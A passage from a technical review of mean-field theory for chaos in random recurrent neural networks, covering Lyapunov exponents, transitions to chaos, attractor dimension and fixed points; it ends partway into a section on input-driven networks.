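$$V \approx \tfrac12\big(g^2\langle\phi'\rangle^2 - 1\big)\Delta^2 + \tfrac{g^2}{24}\langle\phi'''\rangle^2\Delta^4,$$

where the averages are over a Gaussian $x$ with variance $\Delta_0$. Crisanti and Sompolinsky show that the curvature of $V$ increases with $\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is positive, which leaves only two possible shapes. If $g\langle\phi'\rangle$ is above one, $V$ has a single valley with its bottom at zero. If it is below one, zero is the top of a hill with a valley on either side. A larger $\Delta_0$ pushes more neurons into saturation and lowers the average slope $\langle\phi'\rangle$, so for $g > 1$ small starting points give one valley and large ones give two.

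The table lists the possible motions at $g = 2$.

| Starting point $\Delta_0$ | Motion of the particle | Activity this would describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays at zero | Silence |
| Between 0 and 1.92 | Swings back and forth across zero | Periodic |
| 1.92 | Crosses the valley and climbs toward the hilltop at zero, without ever quite reaching it | Irregular, with a decaying autocorrelation |
| Between 1.92 and 2.12 | Oscillates within the right-hand valley | Periodic, around a fixed nonzero pattern |
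| 2.12 | Stays at the bottom of the right-hand valley | A nonzero fixed point |

Above 2.12 the particle would immediately move past its starting point, so there are no further solutions.

The decaying solution needs a starting point exactly as high as the hilltop, where $V = 0$. One can find that point without solving for the motion. With $\Phi(x) = \ln\cosh x$, whose derivative is $\tanh x$, the integral in $V$ has a closed form, and the condition $V(\Delta_0;\Delta_0) = 0$ becomes

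$$g^2 = \frac{\Delta_0^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\Phi(\sqrt{\Delta_0}\,z)\big]},$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. Diego Pazó, in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, uses the formula in this direction, choosing $\Delta_0$ and reading off $g$. For $\Delta_0 = 1.924$ the variance of $\Phi$ is 0.463, which gives $g = 2.00$.

### Two copies of one network

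To choose between these solutions, we can take two copies of the network with the same weights, start them in slightly different states, and see whether they stay together. The cavity argument applies to both copies at once. A given neuron has the state $x^{(1)}$ in the first copy and $x^{(2)}$ in the second, and its two Gaussian inputs are correlated because they arrive through the same weights:

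$$\langle\eta^{(1)}(t)\,\eta^{(2)}(s)\rangle = g^2\,\langle\phi(x^{(1)}(t))\,\phi(x^{(2)}(s))\rangle.$$

The cross-correlation $\Delta_{12}(t,s) = \langle x^{(1)}(t)\,x^{(2)}(s)\rangle$ therefore obeys the same kind of equation as $\Delta$:

$$\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\Big)\Delta_{12} = g^2\,\langle\phi(x^{(1)}(t))\,\phi(x^{(2)}(s))\rangle.$$

If the copies are identical, $\Delta_{12}(t,s) = \Delta(t-s)$. If they differ slightly, $\Delta_{12}(t,s) = \Delta(t-s) + \psi(t,s)$ with a small $\psi$, and the mean squared distance between the copies is $2\Delta_0 - 2\Delta_{12}(t,t) = -2\psi(t,t)$.

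A small change in the covariance of two Gaussian variables changes the average product of their outputs by the average product of their slopes times that change. To first order, then,

$$\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\Big)\psi = g^2D(\tau)\,\psi, \qquad D(\tau) = \langle\phi'(x(t))\,\phi'(x(t+\tau))\rangle,$$

with $\tau = t - s$. We look for solutions of the form $\psi = e^{\lambda(t+s)}u(\tau)$. The squared distance then grows as $e^{2\lambda t}$ and the distance itself as $e^{\lambda t}$, so $\lambda$ is a Lyapunov exponent. Substituting this form gives

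$$-\frac{d^2u}{d\tau^2} + W(\tau)\,u = e\,u, \qquad W(\tau) = 1 - g^2D(\tau), \qquad e = 1-(1+\lambda)^2.$$

This is the Schrödinger equation for a quantum particle in one dimension, with the lag as position, $W$ as potential and $e$ as energy. Lower energies correspond to faster separation, so the lowest one, $e_0$, gives the largest Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda = -1+\sqrt{1-e_0}.$$

In the silent state every slope is one, so $W$ is constant at $1-g^2$. The lowest energy is then also $1-g^2$, so $\lambda = g-1$, which agrees with the circular law.

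### Which solution survives

The same equation shows what is wrong with most of the candidates. Differentiating the stationary equation with respect to $\tau$ gives

$$-\frac{d^2\Delta'}{d\tau^2} + W(\tau)\,\Delta' = 0,$$

so for any solution that varies with the lag, $u = \Delta'$ is a solution of the Schrödinger problem with $e = 0$ and hence $\lambda = 0$. It corresponds to a second copy that follows the same trajectory slightly ahead of the first, where the gap neither grows nor shrinks on average.

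This cannot be the lowest energy, because the lowest-energy solution of a one-dimensional Schrödinger equation never changes sign, and $\Delta'$ is positive just before $\tau = 0$ and negative just after it. There must be a lower energy $e_0 < 0$, so $\lambda > 0$. Nearby states therefore separate in both the periodic solutions and the decaying one.

A periodic solution would describe a network on a limit cycle, but a positive $\lambda$ means that nearby trajectories move away from the cycle, so it is not an attractor. The nonzero static solution is also unstable. Every neuron's activity is constant there, so $W$ is constant at $1-g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle$, which is negative for every $g > 1$ when $\phi$ is $\tanh$. At $g = 2$ it is $-0.37$, and perturbations of the fixed point grow at a rate of 0.17. The decaying solution, however, specifies only the statistics of the activity, so two copies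 of the network can separate completely while both continue to fluctuate with the same $\Delta(\tau)$. A positive exponent is therefore consistent with this solution and means that the activity it describes is chaotic.

Crisanti and Sompolinsky reach this conclusion more formally. They expand the path integral for two copies around each solution and require that the operator governing small fluctuations has no zero eigenvalue. For the static solution, the eigenvalues form a continuous range that starts below zero and includes it. For the periodic solutions, they form bands, like the energy bands of electrons in a crystal, and one of the bands reaches zero. For the decaying solution, the continuous range starts above zero, and the eigenvalues below it are isolated. One of these has $\Delta'$ as its eigenfunction and would be zero, but the infinitesimal term that enforces causality shifts it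 slightly upward.

This test requires two copies because with a single copy, the static solution appears stable at every $g$, as Crisanti and Sompolinsky point out. Pushing one neuron moves the others up or down depending on the random weights, so the average response is zero even if each response grows exponentially. The squared responses do not cancel, and their average can be computed from two copies with the same weights.

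The selection argument holds for infinite $N$, but finite networks can behave differently close to the threshold. Pazó simulated one network of 1,000 neurons with $\phi = \tanh$ while slowly lowering $g$. Chaos ended somewhat above $g = 1$, and the activity became periodic before it died out. The silent state of that network is unstable above $g = 1.006$.

The argument from $\Delta'$ also shows why a decaying autocorrelation implies chaos in this network, though not in general. Because the particle starts at rest, $\Delta'$ is smooth and changes sign at zero lag. External white noise would give $\Delta$ a kink at zero lag, so the argument would no longer apply.

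### Just above the threshold

When $g$ is only slightly above one, the activity is weak and the equations have an explicit solution. Let $\sigma = g-1$. For small $\Delta_0$, $\langle\phi'\rangle \approx 1-\Delta_0$ and $\langle\phi'''\rangle \approx -2$, so the potential is approximately

$$V \approx \frac{k}{2}\Delta^2 + \frac{1}{6}\Delta^4, \qquad k = g^2\langle\phi'\rangle^2 - 1 \approx 2(\sigma-\Delta_0).$$

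The condition $V(\Delta_0;\Delta_0) = 0$ gives $k = -\Delta_0^2/3$. This is much smaller than $\Delta_0$ itself, so $\sigma$ and $\Delta_0$ must nearly cancel in $k$. Hence $\Delta_0 \approx \sigma$ and $k \approx -\sigma^2/3$. Energy conservation then gives $(\Delta')^2 = \frac13\Delta^2(\sigma^2-\Delta^2)$, and the solution is

$$\Delta(\tau) = (g-1)\,\mathrm{sech}\!\left(\frac{(g-1)\,\tau}{\sqrt3}\right),$$

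where $\mathrm{sech}$ is $1/\cosh$. The variance grows from zero in proportion to $g-1$, and the time over which the network's activity stays correlated diverges as $1/(g-1)$. Yadav and colleagues report the same hyperbolic-secant shape near the transition for other odd functions $\phi$.

The Schrödinger potential follows from $W = -\partial^2V/\partial\Delta^2$ evaluated along the solution:

$$W(\tau) = \frac{\sigma^2}{3}\left[1 - 6\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\sigma\tau}{\sqrt3}\right)\right].$$

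This well has exactly two bound states. The upper one is $\Delta'$, with energy zero. The lower one is $\mathrm{sech}^2(\sigma\tau/\sqrt3)$, with energy $e_0 = -\sigma^2$. Substituting this into the formula for the Lyapunov exponent gives

$$\lambda = -1+\sqrt{1+(g-1)^2} \approx \frac{(g-1)^2}{2}.$$

Wells of this shape also appear in the theory of solitons, which are waves that keep their form as they travel. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) finds a direct connection between that theory and the transition to chaos.

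At $g = 1.1$ these formulas give a variance of 0.1, so a typical neuron's state has a magnitude of about 0.3. The autocorrelation decays over $\sqrt3/0.1 \approx 17$ time constants. The Lyapunov exponent is 0.005, so the distance between two nearby states takes about 200 time constants to grow by a factor of $e$. If a neuron's time constant is 10 milliseconds, these two times are about 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds. The formulas keep only the leading terms in $g-1$. Solving the full equations at $g = 1.1$ gives about 20 time constants for the decay and 270 for the growth.

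The autocorrelation therefore decays much faster than errors grow, and the ratio of the error-growth time to the decay time increases without limit as $g$ approaches one. The activity at one moment can be nearly uncorrelated with the activity 100 time constants later, even though a slightly perturbed copy of the network still follows almost the same trajectory.

Chaotic activity near the threshold is also far less unstable than the silent state. At $g = 1.1$, small perturbations of the silent state grow at a rate of 0.1, which is 20 times the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ that the leading-order formula gives for the chaotic state. As the activity grows, saturation lowers the slopes until only a small part of the excess gain remains, and this remainder determines $\lambda$.

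The average squared speed of a neuron, $\langle(dx/dt)^2\rangle$, equals $-\Delta''(0)$, which is $(g-1)^3/3$ for the solution above. *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* (2025) found the same cubic growth using dynamical mean-field theory and confirmed it in simulations. Like the variance and the Lyapunov exponent, the speed rises continuously from zero.

### Stronger coupling

The formula $\lambda \approx (g-1)^2/2$ soon becomes inaccurate. At $g = 2$ it would give 0.5, but a simple bound shows that the true value is much lower. The lowest energy of a quantum particle cannot be below the lowest point of its potential. $W$ is lowest at $\tau = 0$, where it equals $1-g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle$, and so

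$$\lambda \le -1 + g\sqrt{\langle\phi'(x)^2\rangle}.$$

At $g = 2$ this gives $\lambda \le 0.19$. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* uses the same reasoning to derive a necessary condition for chaos, which in the standard network is $g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle > 1$. For a network without the leak, in which the state at each step is the summed input from the previous step, Clark gives an exact formula of a similar form, $\lambda = \ln\big(g\sqrt{\langle\phi'^2\rangle}\big)$ per step.

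For very large $g$, almost every neuron is saturated at $+1$ or $-1$ at any given moment. Crisanti and Sompolinsky find that the variance of their field $h = x/g$ approaches $2(1-2/\pi) \approx 0.73$ in this limit. In the standard notation, $\Delta_0 \approx 0.73\,g^2$, so $x$ typically has magnitude about $0.85\,g$.

A saturated neuron does not transmit small perturbations, because its slope is nearly zero. A neuron transmits them only while $x$ is close to zero, which is a fraction of order $1/g$ of the time, but the weights through which it then acts are of order $g$. In the Schrödinger problem this produces a deep and narrow well. For lags between about $1/g$ and 1,

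$$W(\tau) \approx 1 - \frac{1.43}{|\tau|},$$

and for shorter lags the well levels off at a depth of order $g$. Its area is about $2 \times 1.43\,\ln g$, since the integral of $1/\tau$ from $1/g$ to 1 is $\ln g$. A narrow well of area $A$ has a lowest energy of about $-(A/2)^2$, and therefore

$$\lambda \approx 1.43\,\ln g.$$

Once $g$ is large enough, each tenfold increase in $g$ adds about 3.3 to the exponent. The autocorrelation changes much less. Its decay time approaches a limit of about 2.8 time constants, because multiplying the states of saturated neurons by a common factor hardly changes their outputs.

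Crisanti and Sompolinsky remark that the rate at which nearby trajectories diverge vanishes at large $g$. This is a slip, since their own formula for $\lambda$ grows without limit. The divergence time $1/\lambda$ is what vanishes. (In their discussion of the onset they also call $\lambda^{-1}$ a rate.)

### When chaos appears abruptly

Crisanti and Sompolinsky present $\tanh$ as a prototype for all odd, saturating output functions. Pazó tested this with the family

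$$\phi(x) = \tanh x + \epsilon\tanh^3x,$$

which is odd, has slope one at zero and levels off at $\pm(1+\epsilon)$. Because the slope at zero is one, the silent state loses stability at $g = 1$ for every $\epsilon$. Expanding the condition for the decaying solution at small $\Delta_0$ gives

$$g^2 \approx \frac{1}{1+\phi'''(0)\,\Delta_0}.$$

For $\tanh$ the third derivative at zero is $-2$, so a positive variance requires $g > 1$. If the third derivative is positive, weak chaotic solutions exist below $g = 1$. In this family $\phi'''(0) = 6\epsilon-2$, so it changes sign at $\epsilon = 1/3$.

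A positive third derivative means the output function is steeper slightly away from zero than at zero. Neurons that are already active then amplify their inputs more than silent ones do, so chaos can sustain itself at a gain too low to destabilize the silent state.

With $\epsilon = 1$, chaotic solutions first appear at $g \approx 0.866$, with a variance of 0.27. At $g = 0.87$ there are two, with variances of 0.20 and 0.36. Pazó's simulations indicate that the solution with the larger variance is an attractor. Between $g = 0.866$ and $g = 1$ this attractor coexists with the stable silent state, so the network's initial state determines whether it becomes chaotic or silent.

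The solution with the smaller variance is unstable and separates activity that returns to chaos from activity that dies out. To show this, Pazó took a chaotic network of 4,000 neurons at $g = 0.92$ and multiplied all the states by a common factor, reducing the variance to a fraction $f$ of its original value. At $f \approx 0.2288$ the variance stayed for a while near the value the theory predicts for the unstable solution. Of two runs whose values of $f$ differed by only $10^{-15}$, one then returned to the chaotic attractor and the other went silent.

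The Lyapunov exponent starts well above zero because the autocorrelation still decays at a finite rate where chaos first appears. The Schrödinger well therefore has a finite width and depth, and $e_0$ is clearly negative. In the $\tanh$ network, by contrast, the well becomes infinitely wide and shallow at the onset. Pazó computed the exponent from the theory and compared it with networks of 1,000 and 4,000 neurons. The results were consistent, with a smaller discrepancy in the larger networks.

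The continuous transition found in 1988 therefore depends on the output function being steepest at zero. There is little biological reason to assume this, because the firing rates of real neurons cannot be negative and their responses need not be symmetric around the resting input.

### Thresholds, populations and spikes

Kadmon and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks*, studied the onset of chaos in networks closer to biological ones. Their neurons have an output of zero below a threshold and $x^\nu$ above it, and they belong to excitatory and inhibitory populations with randomly missing connections. These networks have a fixed point in which many neurons fire at constant rates. For a single population, the fixed point becomes unstable to chaos when

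$$g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle = 1.$$

With several populations, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of such terms has to reach one.

The simplest case is an inhibitory population with $\nu = 1$ and a constant excitatory input. At the transition the average input is exactly at threshold, so half of the neurons are active with slope one and the other half are silent with slope zero. The condition becomes $g^2/2 = 1$, so chaos begins at $g = \sqrt2$, as long as the average inhibition is strong enough to keep the activity from diverging. In simulations the largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.121 at $g = 2.2$ and 0.225 at $g = 3$; the theoretical values were 0.126 and 0.232. When the variance of the weights was the same, networks of 7,000 neurons had the same normalized autocorrelation whether they had Gaussian weights, 5 percent of the possible connections or 80 percent of them.

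The onset of chaos is continuous in these networks, but $\lambda$ grows linearly with the distance from the transition instead of quadratically, because of a difference in symmetry. With $\tanh$ and no input, reversing the sign of every $x_i$ turns one solution into another, and the variance $\Delta_0$ has to start from zero at the transition. Threshold neurons lack this symmetry, and their inputs already differ from neuron to neuron at the fixed point, so the decay time of the fluctuations diverges only as the inverse square root of the distance from the transition. In both kinds of network, $\lambda$ scales as the inverse square of the decay time. Kadmon and Sompolinsky argue that linear growth is the generic case, since biological networks do not have the sign symmetry.

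Some output functions have no transition to chaos. If $\nu \le 1/2$, the slope just above threshold is so steep that $\langle\phi'^2\rangle$ is infinite, and an infinite network has no stable fixed point at any gain. In simulations with 5,000 neurons, the activity fluctuated even at $g = 0.1$. A finite network can still have a stable fixed point if $g$ is small enough, because no neuron is then arbitrarily close to its threshold. With an exponential output function, activity is either stationary or explosive, and there is no stable chaotic phase.

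Heavy-tailed weights can also remove the transition from infinite networks but not from finite ones. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, drew weights from Lévy stable distributions, in which very large weights are much more common than in a Gaussian. Mean-field theory predicts that silence is always unstable in these networks when $N$ is infinite. Finite networks still have a sharp transition from silence to chaos, and they stay close to the edge of chaos over a wider range of gains than Gaussian networks do.

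In networks whose neurons emit discrete spikes, a neuron's input is never quite constant, so the network has no fixed point. Kadmon and Sompolinsky studied neurons that fire at random with a rate set by their input, connected by synapses that average over a time $\tau_s$. A synapse averages over $r\tau_s$ spikes per neuron, where $r$ is the average firing rate. In the mean-field equation, the spikes act as white noise with a relative strength of order $1/(r\tau_s)$. This noise turns the sharp transition into a smooth crossover from nearly constant firing rates to large, slow fluctuations. At the gain where the transition would occur without the noise, the variance of these fluctuations, normalized by the total variance of the input, scales as $(r\tau_s)^{-4/5}$, and their correlation time scales as $\tau_s\,(r\tau_s)^{1/5}$. For a given $\tau_s$, a tenfold increase in the firing rate lowers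 the normalized variance by a factor of 6.3 and lengthens the correlation time by a factor of 1.6.

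## Dimension, Lyapunov spectrum and fixed points of the chaotic state

The one-neuron theory of the 1988 network treats the neurons as independent. In a network of 10,000 neurons, however, correlations too weak to appear in the effective equation add up over some 50 million pairs, so the activity does not fill the 10,000-dimensional space evenly, as it would if the neurons were independent. The theory also gives only the largest of the $N$ Lyapunov exponents, and its static solution describes the network's fixed points poorly.

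### The full Lyapunov spectrum

To compute all the exponents $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_N$, one simulates a trajectory and follows $N$ small displacements along it with the linearized equation. Without correction, the displacements would all turn toward the fastest-growing direction, so at regular intervals one makes them perpendicular again, records how much each has stretched, and resets their lengths to one. The exponents are the logarithms of the stretching factors, averaged over time.

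Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2023), in *Lyapunov Spectra of Chaotic Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for the standard network. As Clark recounts, they plotted the exponents against their rank divided by $N$ and found that the curve approaches a fixed shape as the network grows. A network twice as large therefore has twice as many exponents in any given range. Physicists call such chaos extensive and expect it in systems made of many weakly interacting parts, such as distant regions of a turbulent fluid, because each part contributes its own exponents. This explanation does not apply to the standard network, because every neuron connects to every other.

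The exponents also give an estimate of the dimension of the attractor, the set of states on which the network ends up. A small $k$-dimensional volume grows at the rate $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k$. Kaplan and Yorke proposed taking the value of $k$ at which growth and contraction balance:

$$D_{KY} = j + \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|},$$

where $j$ is the largest $k$ for which the sum is not negative. With exponents 0.1, 0 and $-0.3$, for example, areas grow and volumes shrink, and the dimension is $2 + 0.1/0.3 = 2.33$.

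In the standard network, $D_{KY}/N$ is zero at the onset of chaos and rises with $g$, but it stays below about one tenth even when $g$ is large. The leak helps keep it low. The sum of all the exponents equals the average trace of the matrix in the linearized equation. The leak contributes $-N$ to this trace and the random weights contribute almost nothing, so the exponents average $-1$ at every gain, and a few positive ones can balance only a limited number of negative ones.

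At very strong coupling the attractor dimension levels off and eventually falls. Clark sees the fall most clearly in a version of the network that advances in steps of half a time constant, where the dimension peaks near $g = 10$. Saturation probably explains the fall, because it leaves fewer neurons able to transmit a small perturbation at any moment, so fewer directions take part in its growth. The sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents keeps rising over the same range of $g$. This sum estimates the entropy rate, the rate at which observing the trajectory at limited resolution reveals new information about its initial state. The network can therefore become less predictable while its attractor's dimension falls.

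### Counting exponents with a response function

Clark's theory of the full spectrum starts by counting the exponents below a value $s$. Multiplying every displacement by $e^{-st}$ lowers all the exponents by $s$, so the number of exponents below $s$ equals the number of directions that now decay.

Suppose a displacement $v$ along a single direction obeys $dv/dt = av$ and receives a kick of size one at time zero. Instead of fixing the initial condition, we require $v$ to remain finite in both the distant past and the distant future. If $a$ is negative, $v$ is zero before the kick and $e^{at}$ after it. If $a$ is positive, $v$ must be zero after the kick, so it is $-e^{at}$ before the kick, which cancels it. The value just after the kick is therefore one for a decaying direction and zero for a growing one. In a network, the same response averaged over all the neurons is exactly the fraction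 of exponents below $s$, for any $N$.

To calculate the response, Clark replaces the requirement that $v$ be finite with a small penalty on its size, which couples $v$ to an auxiliary field that runs backward in time. Clark then uses a cavity argument, adding one neuron together with its two fields. Some of the feedback contains products of two incoming or two outgoing weights, unlike in the ordinary cavity argument. The squared weights among these products do not cancel, so two memory kernels survive and must be found self-consistently. The slope $\phi'(x(t))$ of the added neuron drives the equations, and the 1988 theory already provides the slope's statistics.

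The calculation assumes that one can take $N$ to infinity before removing the penalty. The resulting spectra agree closely with simulations of 4,096 neurons at $g = 3$ and $g = 5$. Clark had thought the problem intractable. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra produced a first derivation in 100 minutes of independent work. Clark then worked with it and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find the simpler derivation described here.

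### The dimension of the activity

Neuroscientists more often measure dimension with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular patterns of activity across the neurons and the variance $v_k$ along each. The participation ratio estimates how many patterns matter:

$$D_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k v_k\big)^2}{\sum_k v_k^2}.$$

If 50 patterns share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio $D_{PR}$ is 50. When the variances decline smoothly, $D_{PR}$ gives the characteristic scale of the decline, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) explains.

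The participation ratio measures roughly how many linear dimensions contain most of the activity, and it can be much larger than the dimension of the attractor. For example, a closed loop that winds evenly through 100 perpendicular directions is one-dimensional but has a participation ratio of 100. The participation ratio also depends on the choice of variables, so it differs between the states $x_i$ and the outputs $\phi(x_i)$, whereas the Lyapunov exponents are the same for any smooth choice of coordinates.

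Both sums in the participation ratio follow from the covariances $C_{ij}$, the time averages of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_j)$. The result is

$$\frac{D_{PR}}{N} = \frac{C(0)^2}{C(0)^2 + \psi}, \qquad \psi = N\,\langle C_{ij}^2\rangle_{i\neq j}.$$

The covariance between two different neurons is only of order $1/\sqrt N$, but there are about $N^2$ such covariances, so their squares add up to order $N$, the same order as the sum of the $N$ squared variances. In a network of 10,000 neurons, a typical correlation coefficient of 0.026 between outputs is enough to reduce the dimension to about 1,260.

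Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2022), in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, calculated $\psi$ by adding two neurons to the network instead of one. The outputs of the two new neurons are correlated because they receive input from the same neurons, because they connect directly to each other, and because the activity of each reverberates through the network and reaches the other. All these effects are of order $1/\sqrt N$. For the shared input, averaging over the new weights gives a mean squared covariance of

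$$\frac{g^4}{N}\big[C(0)^2 + \psi\big],$$

which contains the $\psi$ of the existing pairs. Since the new pair is statistically like any other, its own covariance must reproduce the same $\psi$, and this closes the equations.

Doing the calculation for every pair of frequencies, with the other two effects included, gives an explicit answer for the standard network:

$$C(0)^2 + \psi = \iint\frac{d\omega_1\,d\omega_2}{4\pi^2}\;\frac{\tilde C(\omega_1)\,\tilde C(\omega_2)}{\left|1-\dfrac{g^2\langle\phi'\rangle^2}{(1+i\omega_1)(1+i\omega_2)}\right|^2}.$$

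Here $\tilde C(\omega)$ is the power spectrum of a neuron's output. The one-neuron theory determines every quantity on the right-hand side. In the chaotic state $g\langle\phi'\rangle$ is slightly below one, so the denominator is small at low frequencies, and slow fluctuations contribute most to the correlations.

As $g$ goes to infinity, the participation ratio rises to 12.6 percent of $N$ for the outputs and 6.02 percent for the states. It follows that no independent random weights can make the activity of this network fill more than about an eighth of the available dimensions. Simulations of 2,500 neurons, with the median taken over 50 draws of the weights, agree with the theory. Just above the threshold,

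$$\frac{D_{PR}}{N} \approx \frac{(g-1)^3}{4.27}.$$

At $g = 1.1$, the dimension is only about two in a network of 10,000 neurons, although small perturbations of the silent state grow in about 160 directions. Most of those directions contribute little to the chaotic activity.

The correlations also have a longer time scale than the activity of any single neuron. Near the threshold they persist for a time proportional to $1/(g-1)^2$, the same scaling as the inverse of the largest Lyapunov exponent. In simulations, the patterns with the most variance were the slowest, and their time scales, which a recording from one neuron would not reveal, grew as the logarithm of $N$.

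Later work extended this result from the participation ratio to the whole covariance matrix. As Clark recounts, Shen and Hu proposed in 2025 that this matrix is the same as in a linear network with the same weights and independent noise driving every neuron, and two analytical studies confirmed this in 2026. The linear network is stable and has no positive Lyapunov exponent, so the covariances cannot be used to tell whether a network is chaotic. The Lyapunov spectrum therefore needed a separate theory.

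Neuroscientists often find that the activity of many recorded neurons varies in only a few coordinated ways, but this may not reveal much about how the neurons are connected. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) shows that random networks, which have no specially organized connections, reach the dimensions seen in experiments once the theory includes the finite length of a recording.

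### How many fixed points there are

In *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, Wainrib and Touboul proposed that chaos arises because the space of states is full of unstable fixed points. A trajectory would approach one along its stable directions, leave along its unstable ones and wander on to the next. They counted the fixed points with the Kac–Rice formula. For a function $f$ of one variable, the number of zeros is

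$$\int |f'(x)|\,\delta(f(x))\,dx,$$

where the factor $|f'|$ makes every zero count once. In a network, $f$ becomes the velocity $dx/dt$ and the slope becomes the determinant of an $N$ by $N$ matrix, which then has to be averaged over the weights.

Wainrib and Touboul argued that near the threshold all fixed points lie close to the silent state, so they evaluated the determinant there. The average number of fixed points then grows as $e^{cN}$, with

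$$c = \ln g + \frac12\Big(\frac{1}{g^2}-1\Big) \approx (g-1)^2.$$

This appeared to match the largest Lyapunov exponent. The paper measured the exponent from squared distances, which doubles the usual value of $(g-1)^2/2$. Both quantities seemed to grow as $\ln g$ at strong coupling, and it conjectured a deep connection between them.

Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated the determinant at the fixed points themselves, for any $g$ above the threshold. They found far fewer fixed points, with

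$$c \approx \Big(\frac23\Big)^4(g-1)^3$$

near the threshold. For $g = 1.1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the earlier formula gives about $e^{100}$ fixed points and the corrected one about $e^2$, or seven, up to factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. The approximation of the determinant is the likely source of the difference. Slopes at the fixed points are slightly below one, and the small resulting error per neuron is multiplied by $N$ in the exponent.

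The correction removes most of the evidence for the proposed connection. Near the threshold, the Lyapunov exponent grows quadratically and $c$ cubically. At strong coupling, $c$ levels off at about 0.26, while the Lyapunov exponent keeps growing. Stubenrauch and colleagues also found that when every neuron receives its own constant random input, a network can have exponentially many fixed points without being chaotic. However, the participation ratio and the mean squared speed of the activity do grow cubically near the threshold, as their $c$ does. *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* suggests that this shared scaling may have a common cause, but nobody has identified one.

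### Where the fixed points lie

In a large network, $\frac1N\sum_i x_i^2$ is nearly constant in time, so the trajectory stays on a thin spherical shell around the silent state. Stubenrauch and colleagues showed that nearly all the fixed points also lie on a thin shell, which is inside the trajectory's shell for every $g$ above the threshold.

The static solution of the one-neuron theory does not describe typical fixed points correctly. At $g = 2$ its variance is 2.12, above the 1.92 of the chaotic activity, whereas typical fixed points have a variance below 1.92. It also makes the states of the neurons Gaussian, but at an actual fixed point their distribution has a sharp peak at zero on top of a broad Gaussian base. The peak comes from the determinant, which gives more weight to states in which many neurons have steep slopes. Stubenrauch and colleagues confirmed the predicted shape with 40,000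 fixed points of a single network of 100 neurons at $g = 4$.

Because the shells are separate, the trajectory cannot travel from one fixed point to the next, but it might still pass above them and be influenced by them. To test this, Stubenrauch and colleagues linearized the network's equation around the fixed point nearest to the current state and used it to predict the velocity. At $g = 5$, the predicted and actual velocities had an average correlation of about 0.5. Moving a reference point toward or away from the silent state hardly affected such predictions, but they quickly became worse as it was rotated, so the difference in radius is not the main source of error. They conclude that fixed points act as partially attracting landmarks. However, they searched for fixed points only in networks of 100 neurons, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance in the velocity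 unexplained.

The speed of the activity is also evidence that the network does not repeatedly come almost to rest. At $g = 2$ the root-mean-square speed of a neuron is about 0.36 per time constant, for states of typical size 1.4. In a large network this average over neurons barely changes with time, so the trajectory never slows down as it would close to a fixed point. *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks* measured the distance that networks of 2,000 and 8,000 neurons travel through state space and found that it grows steadily, at the rate that mean-field theory predicts from the speed, with some discrepancy close to the threshold.

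The same paper suggests that single-neuron statistics reveal little about where a network's states lie in state space. It compares the chaotic network with a system that has the same weights but performs noisy gradient descent on the squared speed. At $g = 1.5$ and $N = 5{,}000$, one noise level gives both systems the same average squared speed and matching distributions of neuron states, yet their states appear to occupy different regions. The evidence is weak because it relies on angles measured from each system's average state. The sign symmetry of $\tanh$ makes the chaotic network's long-time average zero, which has no direction, and the measured angle between the two averages kept fluctuating even with 20,000 samples.

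Fixed points may be more informative in networks without this symmetry. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, studied an inhibition-dominated network of threshold neurons, like the one in which Kadmon and Sompolinsky found that chaos begins at $g = \sqrt2$. Above that gain, their network has exponentially many fixed points, all unstable, but only in a small fraction of directions. At $g = 2.5$, fewer than 4 percent of the directions at a typical fixed point are unstable.

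Yang and colleagues calculated the typical number of fixed points, which can be smaller than the average because rare networks have very many. They also calculated how similar a network's fixed points are to each other, and found that they cluster in a much smaller region than random points with the same statistics would, even though the weights are independent. In networks of 200 neurons, where an extensive search for fixed points is feasible, the time-averaged activity points in almost the same direction as the average of the fixed points. The length of the activity vector, measured in networks of 5,000 neurons, falls between those of the shortest and longest fixed points. The attractor therefore lies inside the region that the fixed points occupy. Yang and colleagues propose that this is why a small fraction of the possible patterns is enough to describe the chaos.

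## Networks driven by input or noise

Until now the network has generated all its activity itself. Suppose that each neuron also receives an outside input $\xi_i(t)$, a Gaussian signal with mean zero and autocorrelation $A(\tau)$, independent of the other neurons' inputs. It can stand for a stimulus or for noise, since the equations are the same. The input does not depend on the weights, so the cavity argument still holds, and the effective equation gains one term:

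$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \eta(t) + \xi(t), \qquad \Delta - \frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2} = g^2C(\tau) + A(\tau).$$

The total noise that drives a neuron now has covariance $g^2C + A$.

A driven network fluctuates at every gain, so irregular activity is no longer a sign of chaos. The test for chaos compares two copies of the network that share their input as well as their weights, so $A$ cancels from the equation for their difference. The Schrödinger problem for $\lambda$ therefore keeps its form, and the input affects $\lambda$ only by changing the statistics of $x$.

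### Why input suppresses chaos

Input makes the states fluctuate more widely, so neurons spend more time in the flat parts of $\phi$, where they hardly transmit small perturbations. This is easiest to calculate in discrete time, for a network without a leak that receives fresh input at every step:

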